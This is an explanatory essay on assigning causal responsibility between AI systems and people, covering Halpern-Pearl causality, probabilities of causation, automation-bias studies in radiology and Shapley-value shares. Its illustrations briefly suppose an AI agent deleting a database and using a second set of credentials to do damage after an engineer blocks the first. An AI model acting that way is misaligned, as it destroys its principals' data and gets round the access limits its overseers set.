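Suppose the hospital calls a patient back only if the software and the radiologist, working independently, both find something suspicious. Both miss the cancer. If only one of them had caught it, the hospital still would not have called, so neither error is a but-for cause of the miss, although together they fully explain it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the hospital's rule were to call when either of them finds something, both errors would be but-for causes. Whether a radiologist's mistake is a but-for cause can therefore depend on a rule that someone else wrote.

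The test also fails when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose an AI agent deletes a database at 2:00, and an engineer had scheduled a faulty script that would have deleted it at 2:05. The agent's command fails the but-for test because the script would have deleted the database anyway. The script fails it too, because the agent had already deleted the database. By this test, the deletion has no cause. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it just before Billy's would have. Doubts about such cases led David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

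Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause handles pre-emption by holding some facts fixed while the investigator changes the act. There are three versions. In the most recent of them, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an act is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome disappears if one changes the act while freezing some set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were.
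3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette started a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not the cause.

In the database case, the script deleted nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the agent's command, the database survives, so the command is an actual cause. Removing the script doesn't save the database, whichever facts we hold fixed, because the agent's command still deletes it.

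When either of two errors would have been enough to produce the outcome, the 2015 version of the definition treats the pair as the cause and each error as only part of it. The 2001 and 2005 versions count each error as a cause by itself, because they let investigators set other facts to values they never had, for example by supposing that the radiologist had read the scan correctly. All three versions count an ordinary but-for cause as a cause. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove any definition "right" and proposes judging definitions by their usefulness instead.

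The result also depends on which facts the model includes. If it includes only that the agent issued a command, the engineer scheduled a script and the database disappeared, the two contributors look identical. The model singles out the agent only if it also includes which deletion took effect, and in a real case that information has to come from logs.

Holding facts fixed can mislead when one party reacts to another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, since an antidote in the wine would have neutralised the poison there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so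 the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Users of AI agents could be in the same position. Suppose an engineer blocks one set of credentials and the agent does damage with another. If the agent would have used whichever set remained, it is misleading to say that the engineer caused the damage by blocking the wrong one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that excludes the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's choice would have been enough to save the victim. It also counts an action as a cause only if whoever took it would have had the same information in the imagined world as in the real one. They compared definitions in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. When they corrected for violations of these two requirements, the maximum total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how they computed responsibility. The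 choice of definition can therefore matter a great deal when parties respond to each other over many steps, as a user and an agent do.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the 2001 definition from a yes-or-no answer to a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given winning vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1.

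Each error has a degree of 1/2 under the hospital's stricter rule, where both readers had to find something, and 1 under the looser rule. These numbers are not shares either, because the degrees of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6.

The formula counts changes regardless of how large or likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If the first voter may split the votes evenly, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change makes the single vote decisive. If the 1,000 votes must stay together, the single vote is not a cause at all. For a joint error, halving a hospital's caseload and getting one radiologist to look twice could each count as one change.

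Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person holding it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A radiologist who sincerely believed that the software never erred would have no blame for signing without checking. But the blame could be high if it were calculated from the beliefs the radiologist should have had. Chockler and Halpern leave open which beliefs to use and note that legal theories differ on this.

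### Errors that a human would have made anyway

For systems in which the AI flags only its uncertain cases, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin ask whether a human working alone would also have made the error. If so, they call the error inevitable; otherwise, they call it avoidable. They tried this on chest X-rays.

| Type of error | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray study |
|---|---|---|---|
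| Inevitable | Yes | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 83 |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism | 73 |

The task was to detect pneumonia. A weaker neural network stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor, so the researchers could run the stronger network on any image to see what the "doctor" would have decided alone. An investigator can't do this with a real radiologist who has already seen the AI's result and learned the outcome of the case.

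The classification handles one kind of error badly. A human reviewing a flagged case may follow the AI's output into a mistake that the human would not have made alone. This error is avoidable by definition, so the AI and the designer are responsible under the classification. But Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold them responsible because flagging would have prevented the error, and here the AI did flag the case.

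Their most debatable choice concerns the 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not flag. They hold the AI and the designer responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, including these 83, although asking the human would have prevented only 73. They argue that a responsible AI should always consider the benefit of asking for help. This makes sense as a rule for designers, because nobody knows in advance which cases the human would also get wrong. A designer held responsible only for errors that asking would provably have prevented would also have less reason to make the system ask about hard cases.

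As causal analysis, however, it conflates two acts, misreading the image and failing to flag it. If the AI had read the images correctly, none of the 83 errors would have occurred, so the misreading is a but-for cause of all of them. The failure to flag resembles a case Halpern discusses, in which an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train still arrives, so in the simplest model flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. Likewise, failing to flag an X-ray changes how the wrong diagnosis is reached, but not the diagnosis itself.

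For those 83 errors, then, the AI's reading contributed causally and the flagging mechanism did not. The mechanism's designer may still be at fault for building a system that was overconfident about hard images, but a patient who sued over one of those errors would have trouble showing that the mechanism made a difference. The stronger network also failed on these images, which is a reason to doubt that the AI's wrong reading was a fault. The reading still contributed to the errors, because the test compares it with a correct reading.

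The other case study, on essay grading, depends even more on its baseline. GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders for American eighth-graders' essays about computers. Each grader gave a score from 1 to 6, and the final grade was the sum of the two. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin compared the final grades with the dataset's reference scores. Agreement was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They subtracted this from 1 to get a "degree of blameworthiness" of 0.522.

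This does not match the paper's own definition, which is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome over a reference action, minus a discount if the AI makes decisions cheaper. An agreement score is not a probability. Subtracting it from 1 also assumes that human graders would have matched the reference scores perfectly, but two new human graders would surely have disagreed with some of them. The 0.522 describes combined grades over a whole set of essays, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 or its human partner misjudged any particular one.

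### What data from many cases can establish

A hospital doesn't know the probabilities in the missed-cancer table for any particular scan, but it may know how often its radiologists miss cancers. Suppose they miss 30% after an AI error and 12% when the AI is right, the same rates as in the example of Ann's headache. Very different mixtures of cases among every 100 scans that show a cancer could produce these rates.

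| How the scan would turn out | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed whatever the AI's result | 12 | 0 |
| Missed only if the AI is wrong | 18 | 30 |
| Missed only if the AI is right | 0 | 12 |
| Found whatever the AI's result | 70 | 58 |

Both mixtures produce 30 misses when the AI is wrong and 12 when it is right. Of the 30 misses when the AI is wrong, its error was necessary for 18 (60%) in mixture A and all 30 in mixture B. Readers may miss some scans only when the AI is right because a radiologist who is tired of false alarms might dismiss a correct warning but search carefully when the software finds nothing. Since nobody sees the same scan read under both conditions, the hospital cannot tell from its records which mixture is real.

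Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far such data can go. They define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred. Write p₁ for the miss rate after an AI error and p₀ for the rate without one. If there is no confounding, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

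With rates of 0.30 and 0.12, the lower bound is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6 and the upper bound is 0.30/0.30 = 1. The data allow no tighter bounds without further assumptions.

The lower bound also equals 1 − 1/RR whenever the AI's error raises the miss rate, where RR is the relative risk p₁/p₀, here 2.5. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that the probability that the cause was necessary is above one half. Tian and Pearl call this requirement conservative, because the true probability can exceed one half even when the relative risk is below 2.

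"No confounding" means that the scans the AI got wrong would have had the same 12% miss rate as the others if the AI had been right. That is doubtful, because a faint tumour can be hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect. Suppose radiologists would have missed 24% of those harder scans even with a correct AI result. The lower bound then falls to (0.30 − 0.24)/0.30 = 0.2, which no longer shows that the AI error was probably necessary for the miss. Researchers could estimate the actual rate by showing new readers the scans the AI got wrong, with its result corrected.

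Combining experiments with ordinary records can sometimes show for certain whether a different act would have prevented the outcome. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug, a trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 14 without it. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves and half take the drug, the death rate is 2 per 1,000 among users and 28 per 1,000 among non-users. The non-users who die make up 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which accounts for every death expected if no one took the drug. So none of the users would have died without it, and the drug was necessary for every death among them. An estimate from the trial alone would have put the probability that it was necessary at only 12.5%. The figures are contrived, and with real samples a difference of one or two deaths per 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

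Further assumptions can narrow the range without new data. If a wrong result from the AI never prevents a miss, mixture B is impossible and the probability is exactly 0.6. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2014), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, derive bounds for a cause that acts only through an intermediate step. These bounds suit software that affects the patient only through the radiologist's decision.

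Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider outcomes that stay partly random even when every cause is known. If no hidden factor affects the outcome, then the outcome without the AI's error would be random and independent of what actually happened. The probability of necessity is therefore the chance of avoiding a miss when the AI makes no error, which is 0.88 here. They also allow for hidden factors under the weaker assumption that an AI error never makes a miss less likely. Their formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.94 on the probability of necessity in this case.

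| Assumptions | Probability that the AI's error was necessary |
|---|---|
| No confounding | 0.6 to 1 |
| No confounding, and an AI error never prevents a miss | 0.6 |
| No confounding, randomness, and an AI error never makes a miss less likely | 0.6 to 0.94 |
| Randomness and no hidden factors | 0.88 |
| Confounding, with 24% of the harder scans missed even after a correct result | 0.2 to 1 |

The figure of 0.88 is hard to justify for a scan, because a tumour's faintness is a fixed fact that the data leave out. It is more plausible for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random. But rerunning an agent still shows only how often each outcome occurs. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when agents act randomly, several causal models can fit their behaviour equally well and imply different counterfactuals. Even if a developer had saved the random numbers behind an agent's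 choices, the result of a replay with a changed prompt would depend on how the sampling software turns those numbers into words.

### Different baselines, different culprits

In the missed-cancer example, the AI's error has an effect of 0.9 when the baseline is a correct result, and the radiologist's error has an effect of 0.7 when the baseline is a competent check. Suppose the realistic alternative to this AI system was an older version that would have caught 60% of cancers like this one. The probability of a miss at that baseline is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the AI's effect falls to 0.54, which is smaller than the radiologist's. If instead the radiologist's baseline is an ordinary reader who checks only half the time, the probability of a miss is 0.65 and the radiologist's effect falls to 0.35. A hospital and a software company could each choose a defensible baseline that makes the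 other side's error have the larger effect.

One way to limit this freedom is to compare everyone with the best they could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does this for two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. The first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and the second has a 60% chance. If neither brakes, they crash, and the first car receives a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, after a sharing rule divides the overlap. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because that is the chance of a crash even if both brake.

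Under this test, a car with better brakes bears more responsibility than one with worse brakes for the same conduct. Similarly, a capable AI system would bear more responsibility than a weak one for the same wrong answer. That is reasonable as a measure of causal contribution, since correcting the capable system's conduct would have done more good. But it would be an odd basis for a penalty, because a company could reduce its share of the responsibility by building a worse product.

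Another approach is to use normal conduct as the baseline. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, adds a theory of defaults to the definition of cause, arguing that structural equations alone do not capture people's causal judgements. An investigator must still decide whether "normal" means common practice or proper practice. Colleagues and professional guidance provide a standard for judging a radiologist, but an investigator may have little to compare a newly released AI model with except its predecessor and the developer's promises.

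## Human mistakes that the AI induced

The but-for test in the missed-cancer example changed one contributor's act and held the other's fixed. But the radiologist may have skipped the check because the software had marked the scan as clear. In that case, the software's error would have partly caused the radiologist's, and an investigator who treated the two as independent would misjudge both.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to adopt a wrong output or to miss something the machine did not flag. People also make the opposite mistake and override a correct output. In that case the AI's answer did not mislead them, and they would probably have made the same mistake without it.

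### Accepting a wrong output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

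| Radiologists | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Tian and Pearl's lower bound uses these rates to give the minimum probability that a wrong suggestion was necessary for a particular mistake. Inexperienced readers were wrong 80.2% of the time after a wrong suggestion and 20.3% after a correct one. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, at least 75% of these readers' mistakes after a wrong suggestion would not have happened with a correct one (0.599/0.802). For very experienced readers the figure is 68%. These rates do not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

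*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) used the other baseline. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Thirty readings are weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, especially since the experts in Dratsch's study were not.

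Language models may make the problem worse because they write so fluently, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did find that wrong advice from a language model made physicians' diagnoses less accurate. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment.

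Because the researchers assigned the physicians at random, the flawed advice very probably caused the gap. But it did not cause every mistake in the group offered it, because consultation was optional and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. An investigator should therefore first establish whether the physician who made the mistake opened the advice.

### When the human and the AI give the same wrong answer

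A person's wrong answer can match the AI's even if the AI did not induce it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation study of breast imaging, counted every wrong answer that matched the AI's as automation bias.

When a person and an AI make the same error, the AI may not have induced the person's mistake. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist using it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist's diagnosis was also wrong without the AI, so only 12 changed from right to wrong.

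Some of those 12 may be due to chance. Another 20 diagnoses went from right to wrong with AI assistance but did not meet the trial's definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI diagnosis, so pathologists evidently do not always read a case the same way twice.

A record of the person's answer just before they saw the AI's is better evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports such records for 46 physicians, who each answered 16 dermatology questions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which left 128 wrong final answers out of 736. The paper's counts can be used to sort these errors.

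| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 17 |
| Right | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

The 17 cases are the clearest candidates for induced mistakes. In the 6 cases below them, physicians dropped a right answer even though the AI had agreed with it, so when a physician drops a right answer after seeing a wrong output, the output did not necessarily cause the change. In the largest group, with 61 cases, physicians did not take correct advice.

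In the 44 cases where the physician and the AI were both wrong at first, the AI's effect depends on the baseline. The physician would presumably have kept the wrong answer without the AI, so the AI's error did not induce the mistake. Compared with a correct AI answer, however, the error may have deprived the physician of a chance to correct the mistake. The physician might have switched, as physicians did in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

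Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. An investigator should therefore recover the citations as well as the answer. The comparison was not randomised, though, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think that a source supported it.

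### Missing what the AI did not flag

An AI system can contribute to an omission without displaying anything false. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition needs its own treatment. Some clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions. For others, the system withheld the incorrect predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

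| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% |

The clinicians who saw the message had confirmed beforehand that it expressed no opinion about the condition, but they still missed more treatments than clinicians did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to other conditions. All participants did the cases without AI first, so the order may explain part of the difference.

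If the comparison is fair, the message was necessary for at least 26% of the missed treatments (0.11/0.42). This lower bound is too low to show that the message probably caused any particular missed treatment.

The result also casts doubt on the test Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use for errors in flagged cases, because a person who has just learned that the AI is unsure may decide differently than they would have alone.

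### The AI's direct effect and its effect through the human

To work out how much of the AI's effect passed through the radiologist, an investigator has to model how the radiologist reacts to the AI's result. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, show why with the example of a patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient does badly. Suppose the patient would probably have recovered if the AI had suggested treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because E would have looked so wrong that the clinician would have replaced it with something that works. In the second case, C may have been no worse a suggestion than E.

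An agent-specific effect separates these possibilities. The analyst keeps the AI's actual output but has the clinician act as they would have after the alternative output. In the missed-cancer example, suppose the radiologist signs off every scan the AI marks clear without looking at it, but checks 80% of those it marks suspicious. The hospital might estimate such a figure from its logs. Combining this figure with the probabilities used earlier gives four results.

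| AI's result | Radiologist acts as if the result were | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Correcting the AI and letting the radiologist react lowers the probability of a miss from 1 to 0.02, a total effect of 0.98. Changing only the radiologist's reaction lowers it to 0.44, so 0.56 of the effect, or 57%, passes through the radiologist's decision about whether to check. The remaining 0.42 is the direct effect of having a correct result in the report.

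The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst corrects the AI's result first and leaves the radiologist's conduct unchanged, the probability falls to 0.1. The direct effect is then 0.90, leaving 0.08, or 8%, for the path through the radiologist. Both calculations are valid. A correct result or a competent check would each have prevented most of these misses, so the path the analyst considers last is assigned only the remainder. Anyone who reports such a percentage should state the order.

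Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, face the same problem in treatments with many steps. They first calculate how much of an action's effect comes through the later actions of people and AI systems, then assign the rest to changes in the patient's condition. In one simulated case of failed sepsis treatment, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it with a particular alternative, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect would have come through the clinician's and the AI's later actions, and 54% through the patient's condition. The researchers then divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI.

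Agent-specific effects behave unexpectedly under automation bias. In the sepsis simulations, the effect through the clinician shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. Similarly, in the missed-cancer example, if the radiologist would have signed any result unread, none of the AI's effect passes through the decision to check, and all of it is direct. This correctly describes the causal path, because the radiologist's conduct did not depend on the output, but it does not mean that the radiologist did nothing wrong.

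The calculations also need an assumption that analysts cannot confirm from records, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call noise monotonicity. Roughly, the analyst must be able to rank each variable's possible values so that a higher value of the hidden random noise never leads to a lower-ranked value, whatever anyone does. In a test with a known answer, their estimates could be far off when they assumed a wrong ranking, although exactly reversing the correct ranking caused relatively little error. The sepsis results were more robust, but the "clinician" in that experiment was a program whose behavior the researchers had set.

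### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

"Overreliance" can mean following an AI too often or following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. It defines reliance as the share of human-AI disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. It then measures how far the actual decisions fall short of those an ideal decision-maker would make with the same information. Reliance loss is the part of this shortfall that the ideal decision-maker would also incur if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did. Discrimination loss is the rest.

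Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. The AI is right about 60 and the doctor about 40, and a perfect judge could tell which of them was right on each scan. The doctor makes the right final decision on 70. If the doctor followed the AI 60 times, that was the right number, so all 30 mistakes come from choosing the wrong scans on which to follow it (discrimination). If the doctor followed it 80 times, even a perfect judge following it that often would have made 20 mistakes, so 20 come from following the AI too often (reliance) and 10 from discrimination. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain available from combining the two sources, which here is the 40 more correct decisions a perfect judge would make than someone who always followed the AI.

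In one experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the researchers suspected that they relied on the AI too much. A later analysis found that participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

These losses are averages over many decisions, so neither can be used to classify a single decision. If a doctor accepts one wrong result, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the doctor trusts the software too much in general or misjudged this scan. Accepting it may even have been the best decision available. Chanda and colleagues count every switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one as a failure, but switching may be reasonable if the doctor knows that the AI is usually right about such questions. Guo and colleagues object to definitions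 of this kind, in which reliance is judged by whether the AI turned out to be correct.

### Who judges first

Guo and colleagues' method also requires a record of the human's judgement before the AI's output could affect it. With that record, an investigator can often rule out inducement, for example when the radiologist had already missed the cancer alone. A correct first answer followed by a wrong final one is good evidence of inducement, though not proof. Some doubt remains because people may take less care over a first answer when they know that help is coming.

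If the AI's output comes first, the investigator has to use other evidence, such as error rates among similar readers, to infer what the person would have decided alone.

Recording the human's answer before showing the AI's may reduce accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 clinicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after giving their own. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second, against 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Without their initial answers, the trial could not have identified the individual cases that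 got worse.

Humans can also influence the AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to ignore them in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. An AI's wrong diagnosis may therefore repeat the clinician's mistake, so matching answers are not independent evidence. The hospital can avoid this by recording the clinician's answer without showing it to the AI.

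### Was it the AI's mistake or the human's job to catch it?

One view is that whoever built and deployed the AI is responsible for a mistake it induced. The person would not have made the mistake alone, and the developer could have predicted it, since experiments keep producing the same reaction. The opposite view is that the radiologist is responsible, because the hospital employed them to catch wrong outputs. If a wrong output excuses the failure to catch it, the radiologist has no responsibility in the cases where the check is needed.

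These views are compatible as claims about causation. If the software led to the radiologist's lapse, both are causes of the miss, because a competent check would still probably have prevented it. The disagreement is about fault, which depends on what a competent person would have done when faced with the same wrong output.

Investigators can test whether a radiologist who missed a cancer was careless. They can show the same scan and the same wrong AI result to comparable radiologists who have a similar workload and don't know the outcome. If most of them also miss the cancer, the original miss is weak evidence of individual carelessness and a reason to examine the software and the hospital. By this test, a very experienced radiologist misled in Dratsch's experiment did nothing unusual, since such readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. An equally experienced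 reader who accepted a false AI finding of an aneurysm would be harder to excuse. However, volunteers may be more careful than usual, and a common mistake can still fall below a proper standard.

Whether the person had a realistic chance to do the job also matters. Dratsch told RSNA News that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. Liu and Wu (2026) tested a similar idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The 96 physicians in the study made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answer. Physicians who were told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in the control group. Those who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right.

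The experiment had 24 physicians in each group and used invented consequences, so it cannot show how a real threat of blame would affect doctors. But it weakens the defence of a hospital that merely wrote "the physician must verify the result" into its policy. A reminder when the physician and the software disagree seems to do more, but it works only if the software has already recorded the physician's own diagnosis, which an investigator also needs.

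## Dividing responsibility into shares

In the missed-cancer example, a correct AI result would have lowered the probability of a miss by 0.9, and a competent check by the radiologist would have lowered it by 0.7. Those figures help a hospital decide which correction would do more good, but an insurer can't use them as shares to split one bill between the hospital and the software company, because they add up to 1.6.

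Most of the demand for shares that sum to one comes from disputes over compensation. Under the general rule in tort law, as Douer and Meyer (2023) describe it in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a court treats whatever is more than 50% probable as certain and awards full damages or none. Comparative responsibility softens this rule by dividing damages in proportion to each party's contribution, often as percentages that a jury picks. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) note in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that even where the law lets a victim collect everything from one defendant, that defendant may try to recover part of it from the others, so someone still has to work out shares.

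### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. (Researchers also use it to explain which inputs drove a model's output, which is a separate application.) To apply it to an error, start with every contributor at its baseline, then switch the contributors to their actual conduct one at a time and record how much each switch raises the probability of the bad outcome. A contributor's share is its average addition over all possible orders:

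share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out contributor i, and n is the number of contributors. The value v(S) is the probability of the outcome when the members of S act as they actually did and everyone else acts at baseline. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the contributors in which exactly the members of S come before i.

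With two contributors there are only two orders.

| Order of the errors | Added by the AI | Added by the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error first | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Radiologist's error first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The AI's share is 0.6 and the radiologist's is 0.4. The rule divides the overlap between the two errors by giving each party, half the time, the benefit of going first.

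The case for this rule rests on a proof by the economist Peyton Young. In 1985 he showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions, which Friedenberg and Halpern restate for blame:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount to be divided.
- Symmetry: swapping the contributors' names doesn't change what anyone gets for the same conduct.
- Strong monotonicity: if a contributor adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share is at least as large.

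Anyone who accepts all three has to accept the Shapley value, but one can reasonably reject them. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility sometimes can't be divided among its members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient supplies a definite fraction of it. On that view, it is a mistake to require efficiency. Symmetry is also open to question, because it gives a doctor and a program the same share when their errors had the same effects, although only the doctor owed the patient a duty of care.

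Reading 0.6 and 0.4 as facts about one patient is also a problem because the probabilities in the example average over cancers that a competent reader would have caught and cancers that nobody would have caught. Suppose that whether the tumour is too faint for a competent check to detect is independent of whether a correct warning would have been ignored. Applying the Shapley value to each possible kind of case then gives the following shares.

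| What would have prevented the miss | Proportion of cases | AI's share | Radiologist's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either correction alone | 63% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only a correct AI result | 27% | 1 | 0 |
| Only a competent check | 7% | 0 | 1 |
| Only both corrections together | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, but no individual case has those shares. An investigator who can find out which row a patient belongs to, for example by showing the scan to other radiologists, should use the shares in that row.

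### Changing the baseline or the list

The shares also depend on what each party's conduct is compared with. Suppose the radiologist's baseline is an ordinary reader who misses 70% of such cancers when the AI marks the scan as clear, instead of a competent one who misses 30%. The AI's error alone then produces a miss with probability 0.7, so its share rises to (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 and the radiologist's falls to 0.2. If the hospital keeps the competent reader as the baseline but compares the AI with the older version that caught 60% of these cancers, the radiologist has the larger share.

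| AI's baseline | Radiologist's baseline | AI | Radiologist | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Competent check | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Correct result | Ordinary reader | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Older version | Competent check | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The 0.12 in the last row is the probability of a miss if both had met their baselines. The events are the same in every row.

The shares depend just as much on which contributors are listed. Suppose every party on the list was necessary, so that better conduct by any one of them would have prevented the miss. In any order, the miss happens only when the last party is added, and each party comes last equally often, so they all get equal shares. For the same conduct, the radiologist's share is 1/2 when only the AI and the radiologist are listed, 1/3 when the investigator adds the hospital, which set the workload, and 1/4 when the investigator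 also adds the vendor, which tested the software badly.

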